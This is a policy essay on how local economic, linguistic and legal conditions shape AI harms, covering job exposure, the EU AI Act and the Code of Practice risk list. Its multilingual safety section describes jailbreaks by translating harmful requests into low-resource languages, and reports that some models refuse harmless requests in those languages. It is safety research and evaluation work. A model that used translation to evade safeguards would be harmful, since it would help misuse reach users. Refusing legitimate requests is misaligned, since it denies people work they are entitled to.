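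## How economic and social conditions change the harm

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to consider regional and linguistic differences within the EU when they assess their systemic risks. These differences matter because the same AI system can do much more harm in one place than in another, even if everyone uses it in the same way.

Suppose a company replaces 100 telephone agents with the same chatbot in each of two countries. In the first, the average dismissed worker finds a similar job after four months and receives unemployment benefit worth 60% of the old wage until then. In the second, the search takes nine months and there is no unemployment benefit. The average worker loses 1.6 months' wages in the first country and nine months' wages in the second, more than five times as much. Only *L*, the vulnerability term in the earlier formula for expected loss,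 differs between the two countries.

Social conditions can affect the other terms too. A country's mix of jobs determines how many workers AI can affect, its languages influence how often safeguards fail, and its public services influence how many mistakes get corrected.

### Jobs exposed to AI in rich and poor countries

Labour economists call a job "exposed" to AI if AI could do or help with a significant share of its tasks. Exposure is an estimate of technical potential. A 2025 exposure index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, came with a warning that its figures do not represent actual job losses, according to eTrade for all.

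Rich countries are more exposed by this measure. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. *Disruption without Dividend?*, an ILO paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), puts exposure at about 32% in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. The two organisations define exposure differently, so the lower figures don't show that the danger has fallen since 2024.

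The ILO index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI modelling. It sorts exposed occupations into four grades. About 17% of jobs worldwide are in the lower two grades, where AI could do some tasks but people would still have to do the rest, so AI is more likely to help workers than replace them. About 8% are in the upper two, where AI could do most of the work.

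Most of the gap between rich and poor countries is in the upper grades, because rich countries employ more clerks and other office workers. In high-income countries, 17% of working women and 11% of working men have jobs at risk of automation, compared with less than 3% of workers in low-income countries. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports a similar World Bank finding that the share of jobs generative AI might automate is over three times as high in rich countries as in low- and middle-income ones.

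Poorer countries have fewer jobs to lose to AI and nearly as many that it could improve, but workers without internet access can't use most AI tools. The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). In Mali, Gmyrek and colleagues found that 12% of jobs are exposed to AI but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, so 1.2% of workers could make practical use of AI in an exposed job. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs and all of them are online.

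The workers without internet access are mostly those whom AI could help. Shop assistants, for example, could use it to manage stock or answer customers' questions. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, but only 4.3% are in Guinea-Bissau. Office clerks, whose jobs AI might replace, usually have internet access even in poor countries. ILO researchers conclude that poor countries may therefore experience the job losses sooner than the productivity gains.

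Clerical jobs in poor countries are also more important than their small number suggests. They make up a large share of the good jobs there, and similar jobs helped many women enter paid work in today's rich countries. If AI replaces these jobs before they become common, fewer people will be able to move out of informal work. Country averages hide this risk because exposure to AI depends more on education than on location. In low-income countries, 32.5% of university graduates have exposed jobs, close to the 37.7% in high-income countries.

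The exact figures are uncertain. Skills surveys in 46 countries show that workers in poorer countries do much less analysis and creative thinking than people with the same job title in richer ones, so the index probably overstates AI's effect in poorer countries. The internet estimates cover 49 countries with 43% of the world's employment and leave out China. They also mostly measure access at home or for private use. A clerk with a smartphone may work in an office that keeps all its records on paper, and AI could not replace that clerk quickly.

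### What has happened in call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for actual job losses, because chatbots can do much of the work and companies can easily move it between countries. Call centres have also given many people in poorer countries their first office job.

In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reported that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

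The decline began in high-income countries at about the time AI chatbots became popular. A comparison with other jobs makes it less likely that this timing is a coincidence. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew about as fast as other office work until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slump would not explain that difference, but the comparison can't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers switching to apps that don't use AI.

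Job growth in the Philippine industry appears to contradict these findings. Contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times.

Both reports can be right. The Philippine figure covers one country and includes outsourced work other than answering calls. If American companies close call centres at home and send the remaining work to Manila, global employment can fall while Philippine employment rises. AI might encourage companies to move work abroad. An early AI tool that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%, according to research described by Fortune (2026). Economists think better translation could also make it easier to hire foreign workers.

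Punongbayan also points out that AI may have replaced some workers even though total employment grew, since the industry might have grown faster without it. In one study, AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. If this happened throughout the industry, the amount of work would have to grow by 15% to keep employment the same. Employment would fall by about 4% if work grew by only 10%, and rise by about 4% if work grew by 20%. Demand could therefore affect employment as much as the technology does, and demand also depends on politics. American lawmakers have proposed measures against moving call centres abroad, which could reduce Philippine hiring regardless of AI's effect.

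The evidence from other jobs is also mixed. An ILO review in June 2026 found that large-scale job losses were still limited. But *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF paper (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and where AI complements workers least. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations have done worse than their peers in other jobs, mainly because companies have hired fewer of them, which counts of dismissals do not capture.

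Much of the harm depends on what happens to workers after they leave their jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The same chatbot would do less harm in a country where training gave more workers access to the better-paid jobs.

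### Safety tests in different languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English. A model may therefore handle Swahili well enough to answer a dangerous request that it would refuse in English. A criminal could exploit this. An ordinary user could also get worse advice without knowing that an English speaker would have received a warning.

In 2023, translating dangerous requests into languages with little training data raised the success rate of attacks on one popular model from under 1% to 79%, according to the 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. That model is now obsolete, and more recent tests have found smaller gaps between languages.

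The largest official tests come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has members in nine countries and the EU (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). One joint exercise tested conversations (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). Another tested AI agents that could use simulated tools, such as email and bank transfers (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

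| | Conversations | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | 9, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu |
| Models | Two with downloadable parameters | One closed, one with downloadable parameters |
| Size of the full test | 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Risks | Privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, jailbreaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
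| Average share of acceptable results | 85% and 74% | About 46% and 23% |
| English compared with other languages | Slightly better overall | Better for one model only |

In the conversation test, native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. Results in the other languages were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese has far more training data than Kiswahili, so a shortage of text can't fully explain these failures. In the privacy tests, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below for the other.

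The agent test did not find a consistent ranking of languages. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a result of 46% by about eight percentage points in either direction, and translation errors sometimes broke the tools. The low pass rates also don't mean that the agents behaved dangerously every time they failed, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task. This happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. Both exercises mainly aimed to improve testing methods, and each reported a single run per language and model.

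The tests showed more clearly that AI models are unreliable judges of safety in some languages. In the conversation test, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful instructions. In the agent test, disagreement reached 41%. A company that checks its Telugu chatbot only with an AI judge could therefore miss many unsafe answers.

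*IndicSafe* (2026) tested 12 South Asian languages, which more than 1.2 billion people speak, and found that safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Some models refused harmless requests in languages with little training data, while others allowed unsafe answers. If agreement required the same result in all 12 languages, even fairly consistent judgements would produce a low figure. For example, if the result in each language independently matched the usual one 85% of the time, all 12 would match for only about 14% of prompts.

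Many languages have hardly any AI safety tests. *LSR* (2026) found no systematic published safety evaluation for Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo, although organisations in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries already use advanced AI in health, law and government. It also cites research in which training on human feedback reduced harmful answers by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but only 20% in those with little.

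Translating English tests is not enough to close this gap. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of harmful requests. Within one language, literal translations and locally adapted versions had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the model's representation of harm in English. This suggests that English safety training doesn't fully carry over, though the evidence is correlational.

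Adapting a model to a local language can also change its safety in ways that are hard to predict. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) retrained models on harmless text in several languages. One very small model then followed harmful requests much more often in every language except Irish, in many cases at twice the previous rate. A larger model from the same family generally followed fewer such requests in English after retraining in other languages. A health ministry that adapts a model should therefore test it again, even if the new training data are harmless.

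### Local law, culture and unequal errors

Even a perfectly translated prompt may not test the same thing in every country. One prompt in the conversation test treated T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" as protected by copyright. The Canadian team that checked the Cantonese answers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help with illegal copying in Canada.

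Local institutions can affect much more serious risks, such as biological attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a paper from an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials. An answer that is low-risk elsewhere may remove one of an attacker's last obstacles there. The paper also recommends comparing a model's help with what a person could find through a web search in the same language. If little technical information is available in that language, the model may add more risk than it would in English.

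Language and poverty can also combine to increase harm. Suppose a hospital's triage chatbot makes errors for 1% of the 90% of patients who speak the main language, and each error costs €100 because they can easily call a doctor. For the other 10%, the error rate is 3% and each error costs €500, since few doctors speak their language. The expected loss is €2.40 per patient. If the hospital multiplied the average error rate (1.2%) by the average loss per error across all patients (€140), it would get only €1.68 and miss that a tenth of the patients bear over 60% of the loss.

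Hospitals and regulators can avoid this mistake by reporting errors separately for each language. They can do the same for income, disability and age if the hospital can legally collect that information.

### Public services with few alternatives

An AI system's error about a state benefit can last until an official or a court corrects it, because the person who depends on the benefit can't switch providers as a customer can after getting bad advice from a shop's chatbot.

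A scandal in the Netherlands shows how much harm using AI to check benefit claims can do, even in a rich country. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and one factor was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay the full benefit over small mistakes. The courts largely supported this harsh interpretation of the law until 2019, so appealing helped few families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

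By itself, a wrong risk score from the model led only to a check, and an honest family might have lost a few hours answering questions. The repayment rules turned these checks into debts of tens of thousands of euros, and the debts lasted for years because appeals failed. The same model would have done far less harm in a system that corrected small mistakes and let families keep the rest of their benefit.

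AI can also be more valuable where services are scarce. Suppose a triage chatbot misses 10% of urgent cases. In a city, it replaces a nurse who misses 5%, so the number of missed cases rises from 50 to 100 per 1,000. In a remote district with no nurse, 40% of urgent cases get no care in time. The same chatbot could reduce that number from 400 to 100 per 1,000 if an ambulance comes when it calls one.

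*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) found benefits of this kind in Nairobi. The study tested a tool that checks clinicians' work, using data from 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At first they often left its most serious warnings unresolved, but they did so less often after the clinics trained and encouraged them to use it. There was no significant difference in how many patients recovered. Researchers from OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped write the study. The results are promising, but they don't show what would happen if a clinic used AI to replace trained clinicians rather than assist them.

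The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes a broader case for "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that provide scarce expertise, such as medical screening and weather forecasts for farmers, through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. The report recommends adapting these tools to local languages and institutions. It also recommends avoiding dependence on a single supplier, which is sensible because a district that stops training nurses will be much more vulnerable if its only AI supplier raises prices or closes.

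The effect of AI on public information also varies with social conditions, but it is harder to measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. These experiments measure persuasion under controlled conditions, not effects on election results. A false story about a polling station would probably do less damage in a town with a trusted newspaper and a working election hotline than in one where voters trust neither journalists nor officials.

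### How adaptation changes the risk from an unchanged model

A society can reduce the harm from AI without changing the AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability when a given number of people have access to it. They argue that adaptation will become more important because governments will find it harder to restrict a capability as more developers acquire it. Restrictions also prevent beneficial uses.

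They divide adaptive measures into three kinds, depending on where the measure interrupts the path from a capability to lasting harm:

- **Avoidance** makes a harmful use less likely. For example, a law might punish people who fake recordings of election candidates.
- **Defence** stops a harmful use from causing the first injury. Broadcasters could check recordings before playing them.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. An election authority could quickly correct a false claim or extend voting hours.

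Society then must repeatedly assess risks, choose responses and carry them out. Bernardi and colleagues call society's ability to keep doing this "resilience".

The risk from an unchanged model can rise as well as fall. Suppose criminals use a voice-cloning model to call 10,000 people a month while pretending to be relatives, and 2% of those people each send €1,000. The monthly loss is €200,000. If banks delay suspicious transfers and stop three quarters of these payments, the loss falls to €50,000. If the criminals then automate their calls and reach 50,000 people a month, it rises to €250,000.

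Dependence on an AI system can also increase the risk. In the earlier benefits example, staff and claimants caught 40% of the system's 1,000 errors, and the rest cost €1.8 million. If the agency later dismissed experienced staff because the system seemed reliable, and staff and claimants then caught only 20% of the errors, the loss would rise to €2.4 million. A recession could also increase the harm by leaving more claimants without savings. An assessment of a system can therefore become outdated even if the provider does not update it.

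More than half the population uses AI in some countries, according to Bengio and colleagues, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries that adopt AI later might benefit from others' mistakes. For example, a health ministry that waits a year can learn which safeguards worked elsewhere. But late adoption offers little protection against misuse from abroad. A scammer can clone a voice and call someone who has never used AI, in a country whose police have no training in such cases.

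Adaptation therefore works best where people already have competent institutions and money to spend. It may also shift responsibility from developers to potential victims, for example if banks tell elderly customers to recognise cloned voices instead of delaying suspicious transfers. It is much less suitable for harms that are catastrophic the first time, because it depends partly on learning from failures. These risks still require limits on capabilities and access while defences develop.

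### Social position in Articles 7 and 27 of the AI Act

Some of these conditions count under the EU's AI Act, but mostly when legislators and the Commission decide which types of use are high-risk. Article 7 gives 11 criteria that the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list in Annex III, and several concern the people affected more than the technology.

| Criterion in Article 7(2) | What the Commission considers |
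|---|---|
| (f) Extent of harm | How severe it could be, and whether it could affect many people or hit a particular group disproportionately |
| (g) Dependence | Whether people depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out |
| (h) Power and vulnerability | Whether people are in a weak position relative to the deployer, for example because of their status, knowledge, age, or economic or social circumstances |
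| (i) Reversibility | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome |
| (j) Benefits | How large and likely the benefits are for individuals, groups or society |
| (k) Existing law | Whether EU law already provides effective redress and prevention |

These criteria distinguish the benefits claimant from the shop's customer well. The claimant can't opt out, has less power than the agency and may be unable to reverse an eviction. But the Act doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria, so a large benefit to many people might count against a severe harm to a few.

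The criteria apply to a type of use across the whole EU, so a regulator cannot use them to classify a benefits system as high-risk only in towns without a good appeals office. Before adding a use, the Commission must also find that it poses at least as much risk as uses already on the list, and the use must fall within one of the eight existing areas. Text-based AI companions for lonely teenagers might meet several of the criteria, but companionship is not one of those areas, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to change the law to include them.

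Article 27 deals more directly with local conditions by requiring certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. The duty is part of the high-risk rules for listed uses, which begin to apply in December 2027.

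In its assessment, the deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Two benefits agencies with the same software should therefore produce different assessments if only one has enough staff to handle appeals. The deployer must update its assessment if these conditions change.

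Article 27's main weakness is that it requires an assessment but sets no limit on the remaining risk. The agency must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need approval before using the system. An agency could accurately report that its appeals take 14 months and still use the system. Other laws might stop it, and the authority could investigate, but claimants would depend on someone acting on the report.

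The duty also excludes many private deployers. A private recruitment agency normally doesn't have to make this assessment, even though an unemployed applicant has little power to object to its ranking tool. The tool's provider must still manage risks under Article 9, which includes considering effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Under Article 10, the provider must also use data that suits the geographical and social setting the tool is meant for, as far as the tool's purpose requires. But the provider may not know that one agency serves mostly recent immigrants who write CVs differently.

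### Whether a system's class should vary by place

If the harm depends so much on local conditions, lawmakers could let an AI system's legal classification vary with them. An AI system for benefit claims might be high-risk in a region with poor claimants and slow courts but not in a richer one with good legal aid.

The strongest objection is that people deserve equal protection, so their legal rights should not depend on an official's opinion of their neighbourhood. Poor people in rich regions would lose protection because their neighbours had savings. An area's status could also change every year. A government that wanted to use AI cheaply would have a reason to exaggerate the quality of its services.

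Classes that varied by region would also undermine the EU's single market. A company that sold benefits software in 27 countries might need to check the class in hundreds of regions, and a change in one region's courts could make a legal sale illegal. Large suppliers could probably manage this, but small ones might sell only where the rules were lightest. Poorer regions would then lose access to some products, including some that could help them most.

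But putting a system in the same legal class everywhere doesn't protect people equally. In the earlier benefits example, each claimant had a 0.6% chance of suffering an uncorrected error at the agency without a good appeals office and a 0.1% chance at the agency with one. If the same rules applied to the software at both agencies, claimants at the first would still face six times the risk.

A better solution is to keep the class the same everywhere and vary some of the deployer's duties. Every provider of benefits software would meet the same requirements, so it could sell one product throughout the EU. An agency whose claimants couldn't easily appeal would have to do more, such as having an official review every refusal or continuing payments until an appeal ended. Article 27 already requires agencies to collect much of the information needed to set such duties, but it would need minimum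 standards to make agencies act on that information.

Under this approach, the agencies with the weakest services would have the heaviest duties and often the least money to meet them. Some might give up a system that would have made fewer mistakes than their overworked staff. Governments could reduce this problem by funding an appeals service that several agencies share. They could also let each agency choose how to meet a fixed target, such as correcting 90% of wrongful refusals within a month. They could then check a random sample of closed cases to estimate how many errors went unreported.

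## What a fixed list of systemic risks can and cannot capture

If several agencies sample their closed cases and compare the errors, they need common names for what went wrong. Otherwise, one agency may record a wrongful refusal as "bias", another as "unreliable output" and a third as "a data problem", and nobody will notice that all three have the same cause. A risk taxonomy, a fixed set of named categories, gives them a shared vocabulary.

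Taxonomies also help people compare documents and notice omissions. A company that has tested whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether it leaks private data, may notice the gap when it goes through a list. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a database that people use for such comparisons. The December 2025 update added nine risk frameworks and about 200 categories, bringing the total to over 1,700 coded risks. No company could assess all of these before releasing a model, so somebody has to choose a shorter list.

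### Thirteen categories from 86 documents

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, made a shorter list from the academic literature. They searched three databases for phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". They had tested two sets of search terms on samples and kept the one with the higher share of relevant results (24.8%, compared with 13.4%).

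The search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents. After a closer check they included 86.

From these they drew up 13 categories of risk. Seven concern things that AI could harm: the economy, democracy, security, information, the environment, fundamental rights and non-humans. The other six are discrimination, warfare, power, control, governance and irreversible change. They also listed 50 sources, which cause or contribute to a harm. Some sources are technical, such as biased training data. Others come from how people use AI, such as overreliance on it in critical sectors, or from the market around it, such as dependence on a few providers.

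Uuk and colleagues listed the risks that academics discuss without judging how plausible each one is, so the table can include both speculative and well-documented risks. They called the paper a first version, based on a rapid review of the documents, and planned a more thorough version. The more thorough version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

The search covered only documents in English and excluded newspapers and blogs. If an AI system harmed people in a small country and only local journalists wrote about it, the search would miss the case. This probably affects the 50 sources of risk more than the 13 categories, which are broad enough to cover most harms. A local cause, such as an unusual rule about repaying benefits, might never appear in an English-language journal.

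The taxonomy lists its categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary across contexts and over time. A universal ranking would hide this variation. Job losses may be the most urgent risk in a city full of call centres, and false information the most urgent in a country about to hold an election. But a regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide what to inspect first, and the taxonomy doesn't contain the information about exposure and vulnerability needed to make that decision.

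One event can also belong in several categories, because the categories classify different things. "Democracy" and "economy" name what AI might damage, "irreversible change" describes how long the damage lasts, and "governance" covers failures to regulate AI at all. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, but anyone who added up the incidents in each category would count some incidents more than once.

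### Two meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" has no settled meaning. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. A footnote notes that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so it depends first on what the model can do.

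The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, names four "specified" systemic risks. The 2026 report covers all four but puts none of them in its systemic category.

| Risk | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
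| Manipulation | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Specified systemic risk |
| Disruption of the labour market | Systemic risk | Not specified, though providers must consider economic security |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic risk | Not specified, though manipulation covers part of it |

A minister who read that systemic risks from AI were growing would therefore need to know which document the claim came from. The right response might be to retrain office workers if it came from one, and to protect laboratories and computer networks if it came from the other.

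Suppose a popular chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than it suggests to equally qualified men. Each year 50,000 women ask it for salary advice, and a quarter of them end up earning €2,000 a year less because of it. Together these 12,500 women lose €25 million a year, but each sees only her own answer, so none of them is likely to notice the bias.

This case clearly fits under "discrimination" in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, and could also fit under "fundamental rights" or "economy". Several of the sources of risk they list also apply, including biased training data, the use of one platform at large scale and the difficulty of recognising harm.

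The case also fits the 2026 report's meaning of "systemic", because the loss comes from widespread use. But the report doesn't cover bias as a topic. The first edition, in 2025, covered it along with privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the second concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel. Part of the case might still count as a reliability problem, since the report treats misleading advice as a malfunction. A company that used the report as a complete checklist could easily overlook the salary gap.

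Whether the risk is systemic under the AI Act depends on the model's capabilities as well as the women's losses. If an older, weaker model would give equally biased advice, the provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. If the company replaced its advanced model with a cheap one that had the same bias and the same users, the women would still lose €25 million, but the case for calling the risk systemic under the Act would be much weaker. If the company instead kept the advanced model and only 50 women a year asked about salaries, the loss would fall to about €25,000, and few people would call it systemic under either definition.

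### How the EU's list shrank from six risks to four

The Code of Practice went through three drafts before the final version, and the biased chatbot would have had a different status under the early ones. The European Commission published the first in November 2024, with a taxonomy of systemic risks as one of its main parts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept this approach with some changes. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

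| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory if illegal and large-scale |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight, including through automated AI research | Compulsory if illegal and large-scale |
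| Third draft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | An example to consider |

Even the first two drafts might not have covered the biased chatbot. They included only illegal discrimination, and the chatbot's provider could have argued that giving women worse advice is not the same as paying them less. But the provider would at least have had to look for discrimination and explain what it found.

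According to the second draft, a risk belonged on the list only if international guidance recognised it sufficiently and providers could assess it meaningfully. The second condition is practical, but it favours harms that a company can test for in-house. For example, a company can test in a week whether its model explains how to make a weapon, but measuring the model's effect on women's pay would take much longer and require other people's data.

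The second draft also asked providers to consider what would happen if many systems relied on a small number of models and one of them failed. The earlier example of fifty benefits agencies sharing one model fits this scenario. The final text omits the scenario but mentions risks to critical sectors and infrastructure, which could include the agencies if read broadly.

### The dispute over the list

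Outside groups criticised the list from the first draft onwards. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, objected that the list favoured catastrophic risks over more concrete ones. It saw little clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it thought spending heavily on these risks was a poor use of providers' limited resources.

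That criticism is less convincing two years later. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's Astra models have also broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Both findings make it reasonable to require tests for these capabilities, although neither measures marginal risk. They don't show that discrimination should have been removed from the list.

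Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticised the third draft for moving discrimination to the optional list. One argument for such a move was that these risks arise in finished AI systems, so the companies that build those systems should deal with them. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups replied that the AI Act requires model providers to assess all systemic risks, even if other companies also have duties. They also worried that a list without these risks would mislead providers about what their models could do.

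The argument for leaving discrimination to system builders works well for a recruitment tool, because the Act's high-risk rules will require the tool's provider to manage discrimination. The argument is weak for the salary chatbot, because the high-risk list covers tools that employers use to select or manage staff, but probably not a general chatbot that advises employees about pay. If the model's provider doesn't have to look for the bias either, perhaps nobody will check for it.

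CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to another reason for the change, that only risks arising strictly from high-impact capabilities should be assessed. CDT pointed out that general-purpose AI models amplify existing risks through their unprecedented scale as well as their new capabilities. The €25 million loss is an example, because although the bias may be old, a single human careers adviser could never have passed it on to 50,000 women a year.

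The drafters had to work within the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe disagreement during the negotiations about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or treat other groups of risks with equal concern. Fundamental rights hardly appear in the final list except under harmful manipulation. A longer list would have been fairer to the victims of ordinary harms, but it might have been easier for a provider to challenge in court.

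Updating the Code could correct some of its mistakes. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from a company that hosts open AI models, criticised the third draft's choice of risks but welcomed the prospect of regular updates, which would let companies concentrate on immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. But each update would also reopen the argument about which risks to include.

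### How the final Code looks for other risks

The Commission released the final text of the code of practice on 10 July 2025. A company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act, but following the code isn't conclusive proof. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support that month, while Meta said it would not sign.

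The four specified risks are only a minimum. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must also search for others before it releases a model. For the biased chatbot, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The provider lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Non-discrimination is one of the Code's examples, so the salary bias should be a candidate.
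2. It examines the nature and sources of each candidate. Discriminatory bias is one of the listed sources, and so is the number of users.
3. It decides which candidates are systemic, and adds the four specified risks in any case.
4. It writes scenarios for each identified risk. In one, graduates might use the chatbot to prepare for their first pay negotiation.
5. It gathers evidence from outside the model, for example by interviewing people from vulnerable groups, and tests the model itself.
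6. It works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
7. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk and assess it again before going ahead.
8. It monitors the model after release and updates its assessment if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

The provider could easily exclude the salary bias at the third step. The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the Act, and one is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Growing with the number of users is only a "contributing" characteristic. The provider could therefore accept that 50,000 women get biased advice, but exclude the bias after concluding that a weaker model would give the same advice. The provider must describe how it identified its risks in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which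 could challenge this conclusion if it noticed the problem.

If the bias passes the third step, testing for it is fairly easy. The provider could send the model 1,000 pairs of questions that are identical except for the person's gender and compare the suggested salaries. Measuring the effect on actual pay is harder, because some women will ignore the advice and some employers have fixed pay scales.

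The Code requires tests to match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. Its examples are technical, such as giving the model the same tools in the test as in the product. The first draft went further and gave the example of testing a multilingual model in several languages to reflect European diversity. The final text still allows this, and it requires test results to be a good guide to behaviour outside the test. But without that example, a company that tested salary advice only in English could more easily claim to have done enough.

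Monitoring after release matters most for gradual harms. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. A test before release can detect a €2,000 gap in the chatbot's advice, but it can't measure how pay changes after three years of that advice.

The Code suggests collecting complaints, studying usage data in ways that protect privacy, and supporting outside research. Complaints would help little here because the women don't know that men get different advice. If the provider runs the chatbot, it must monitor the model as part of that product. If a recruitment website runs the chatbot, the provider may never see the conversations and would depend on the website or independent researchers to find the problem.

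### Why user numbers affect the assessment but not necessarily the tier

Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code takes the setting into account by listing sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities and tendencies, including human oversight, access to tools and the balance between attackers and defenders. It also lists the number of users, including those who reach the model through another company's product, and the vulnerability of the social or natural environment that the model may affect.

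These factors have less influence when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, a provider normally sorts each risk into tiers that it defines in advance. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The second draft allowed providers to define tiers by the expected scale and type of use instead.

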